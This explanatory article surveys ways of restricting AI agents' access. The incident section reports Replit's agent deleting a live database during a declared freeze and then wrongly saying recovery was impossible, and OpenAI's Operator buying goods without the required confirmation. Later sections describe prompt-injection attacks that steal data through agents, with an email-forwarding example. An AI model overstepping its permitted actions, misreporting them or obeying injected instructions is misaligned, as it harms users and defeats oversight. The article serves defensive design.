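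An organization using the framework lists the risks that apply to an agent and rates each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It must then apply technical controls to every risk that reaches the thresholds it has set. In one of the framework's two hypothetical examples, a research assistant that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, and 10 of them reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. In the other, a coding agent that can run code, manage files and change system settings has 48 applicable risks, and 25 of them reach the thresholds.

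These totals do not measure how much riskier the coding agent is, because the example gives its owner a stricter threshold for likelihood. The ratings are also rough judgments. The framework rates the likelihood that the coding agent will delete database tables at 4 out of 5, even though it calls such failures "relatively rare". It rates the impact at only 3 because the agent works only on a test version of the app. This limit on access reduces the risk before the organization adds any controls.

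Stix and colleagues first ask whether an AI system should be used in a given setting at all. The Singapore framework mostly assumes that the organization wants to use an agent, and helps it choose safeguards. This makes the framework more useful to a developer who needs a checklist, but less useful to a government deciding whether agents should run a power grid.

### A deleted database and an unwanted purchase

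The two incidents that Stix and colleagues class as minor deviations, both from 2025, show how limits on agents fail in practice. In one, in July, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent's messages said that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin restored the data.

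The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke another one seconds later. In a video about the agent's other errors, including creating a database of 4,000 fictional people, Lemkin said he had told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". Replit's chief executive responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving recovery and promising a mode in which the agent could only plan.

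The other incident involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, in an account that NZ Herald republished, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler logged it in to grocery services so that it could compare prices, and this also let it use the credit cards saved there. Operator bought eggs for $13.19 from Instacart, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. AI Incident Database's *Operator* entry dates the purchase to February 7. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and told Fowler it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

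Both incidents did little lasting harm, unlike some later ones. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was facing a costly controversy over agents that had breached outside companies' services.

### Barriers ranked by who can lift them

An operator can enforce the same limit in several ways, which differ mainly in who can lift it. The first five barriers in the table are ordered from easiest to hardest to lift. The last one, withholding a password or payment card, can be combined with any of the others.

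| Barrier | Who can lift it | Would it have saved the database? | Would it have stopped the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nobody has to, since the model may not follow it | No, it failed | No, it failed |
| Approval prompt | The user, with one click | Only if Lemkin had read it and refused | No, Operator did not show one |
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's administrator | Only if it blocked the live database | No, the shop had to stay reachable |
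| Separate firewall | The network's administrator | Only if it blocked the live database | No, the shop had to stay reachable |
| Missing cable | Someone at the machine | Yes, but the agent could not have worked online | Yes, but it could not have compared prices |
| Withheld password or card | Whoever holds it | Yes | Yes |

An instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else, so a web page or an email can contradict it. An approval prompt works only if the program displays it and the user reads it carefully. In Operator, the model itself apparently had to recognize when to ask. The operating system enforces a sandbox regardless of what the model writes, but the sandbox runs on the same computer as the agent's programs. A firewall on another machine still works if the agent takes over the computer it runs on. A computer with no network cable and no wireless radio has no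 connection for software to switch back on.

Few agents could work without a network connection, because the model usually runs in its developer's data center and the rest of the agent has to communicate with it. Only an organization that runs the model on its own hardware can disconnect the agent completely and still use it.

Network barriers could not have stopped Operator's purchase without also blocking its search, because the same website displays prices and takes orders. Fowler could have prevented the purchase by using a shop account with no saved card, or one with a card limited to $10, since the bank would have declined the payment. The login let Operator do more than the search required. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the general problem that a valid password may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

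Replit's agent could have used a password that worked only on a copy of the database, or one that let it read live records but not delete them. Someone else would have had to transfer each finished change to the live app. That extra step might defeat the purpose of using an agent on a hobby project, but it is a small burden for a company with thousands of customers.

### What approval prompts achieve

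Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid professionals in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

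Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to a classifier, an automated check that reviews each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The participants were not working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful when their own code is at risk. But in real use, many developers turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 5% of users have set a rule that allows any command. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers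 only flagged sessions and users generally chose their own mode.

Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. It still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which is far too many if one of them could erase a hospital's records. Anthropic recommends people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own experiment suggests they are bad at it. Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests, though they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

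### Sandboxes and passwords outside them

A sandbox reduces permission requests by letting an agent work freely within fixed boundaries. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in internal use. At that rate, a developer would see about ten requests in a session instead of 60, well short of the point at which Anthropic's participants refused least often.

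The sandbox's limits on files and on network connections depend on each other. An agent with unlimited network access could send out any secret file it could read. If it could modify any file, it could change the system's settings to give itself network access. The operating system applies the limits to the agent and every program it starts. All internet traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an approved list. When the agent tries to reach a new site, the proxy prompts the user, so this protection still depends on the user's approval.

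The online version of Claude Code also keeps sensitive credentials out of the sandbox. The agent receives a limited credential that works only with another proxy. When the agent uploads code, this proxy checks that the destination is permitted, attaches the real credential and forwards the upload. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model. The limited credential could still be misused from inside the sandbox, but only for uploads that the proxy permits.

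Any software barrier can have flaws, and AI is becoming good at finding them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help.

### Dangerous combinations of access

Several kinds of access can be harmless separately but dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can exploit this combination through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Language models receive their owner's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence, and they cannot reliably determine which to follow.

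An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent has access to the data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls preventing the last of these *confinement*, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time could easily miss the problem. Users can now connect tools from many suppliers to one agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and no supplier sees the whole set. A single tool can also create the problem. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, where programmers store code, that could read public messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

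Filters for malicious instructions help less than their success rates suggest, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but attackers can learn from their failures.

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of notes, argues that of the three parts of the trifecta, an agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by restricting outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data. Willison welcomes the mode because it appears to use fixed rules rather than an AI judge, which an attacker might persuade. A hidden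 instruction can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it removes some functions, and recommended it for people at higher risk.

### An email agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

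- **A:** It processes untrusted input.
- **B:** It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data. Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that summarizes a user's email and answers some of it. An attacker sends the user a spam message with hidden instructions to collect and forward private emails. The agent reads the message while preparing its summary, then searches the inbox and sends the results to the attacker, using only functions that the user wanted it to have.

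The designer can break this chain in three places:

| Property removed | Change to the agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | It reads only messages from trusted senders | No help with mail from strangers |
| B: private data | It works in a test mailbox with no real messages | Almost no practical use |
| C: free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves the draft | Some replies have to wait |

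For most people, restricting whom the agent can write to would be the least inconvenient option. If the agent writes 40 replies a day and 36 go to people on the user's list of approved recipients, the user has to check only four drafts, few enough to read properly. The agent must not be able to add names to the list, or a hidden instruction could make it add the attacker before writing to them. Restricting whose messages the agent reads is less secure than it looks, because a criminal who takes over a friend's account becomes a trusted sender.

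Meta says an agent can sometimes change configuration safely during a session. For instance, it could search the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not switch back, because a hidden instruction from the web may still be in the model's context.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's approved examples is a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted text. Replit's agent had similar powers when it deleted Lemkin's database without an attacker's involvement. Operator had all three properties while it shopped, so the rule would have required human approval for the purchase. OpenAI already required that approval, but the safeguard failed.

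### Separating the plan from the data

Email agents often need to read messages from strangers and act on them. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that allows this by preventing untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a plumber's latest email and add the appointment to a calendar:

1. One model sees only the user's request, not the email. It writes a short program: get the latest email from the plumber, extract the date and time, and create a calendar entry.
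2. A second model reads the email and extracts the date and time. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter compares these labels with security rules, and blocks the action or asks the user if it would break one.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the second model may be misled, but it can only return a false date or time and cannot add a step to the program. The labels matter when the plan depends on untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to send a document to the address in an email, an attacker could supply a different address. The labels would mark the address as coming from an untrusted source and the document as private, so the interpreter could stop the transfer.

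AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognizing malicious text, and Willison called the design "a promising new direction". But the guarantee depends on the quality of the security rules, which someone has to write for every tool. It also doesn't cover a false summary or a bad plan from the first model. If the rules often require the user's approval, they will cause the same fatigue that Anthropic measured.

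### What standards bodies asked for in 2026

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, including how operators could restrict an agent's access to its surroundings, how they could monitor it and how well they could reverse unwanted actions. In a February paper, NIST asked how organizations should identify agents, authorize them and keep records of what they do. It also asked how to apply least privilege when, unlike with a payroll program, nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

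Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority went further that January by publishing a governance framework for agents. It advises organizations to limit the tools and data each agent can use, give agents their own identities, and require human approval at important points. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much to check it properly. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's requests created no legal duties.

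These measures help an organization control its own agents, but they give a regulator little evidence about an organization that wants to evade a rule. Once an inspector leaves, an administrator can open a firewall, restore a password or plug in a missing cable in no more time than a software update takes. A limit is harder for the organization to lift if someone else enforces it. A bank can cap an agent's payments, a cloud company can refuse to rent it more computers, and either can show a regulator its records. But the organization could open an account with another bank or cloud company, so the regulator would still have to find out which accounts the agent uses.
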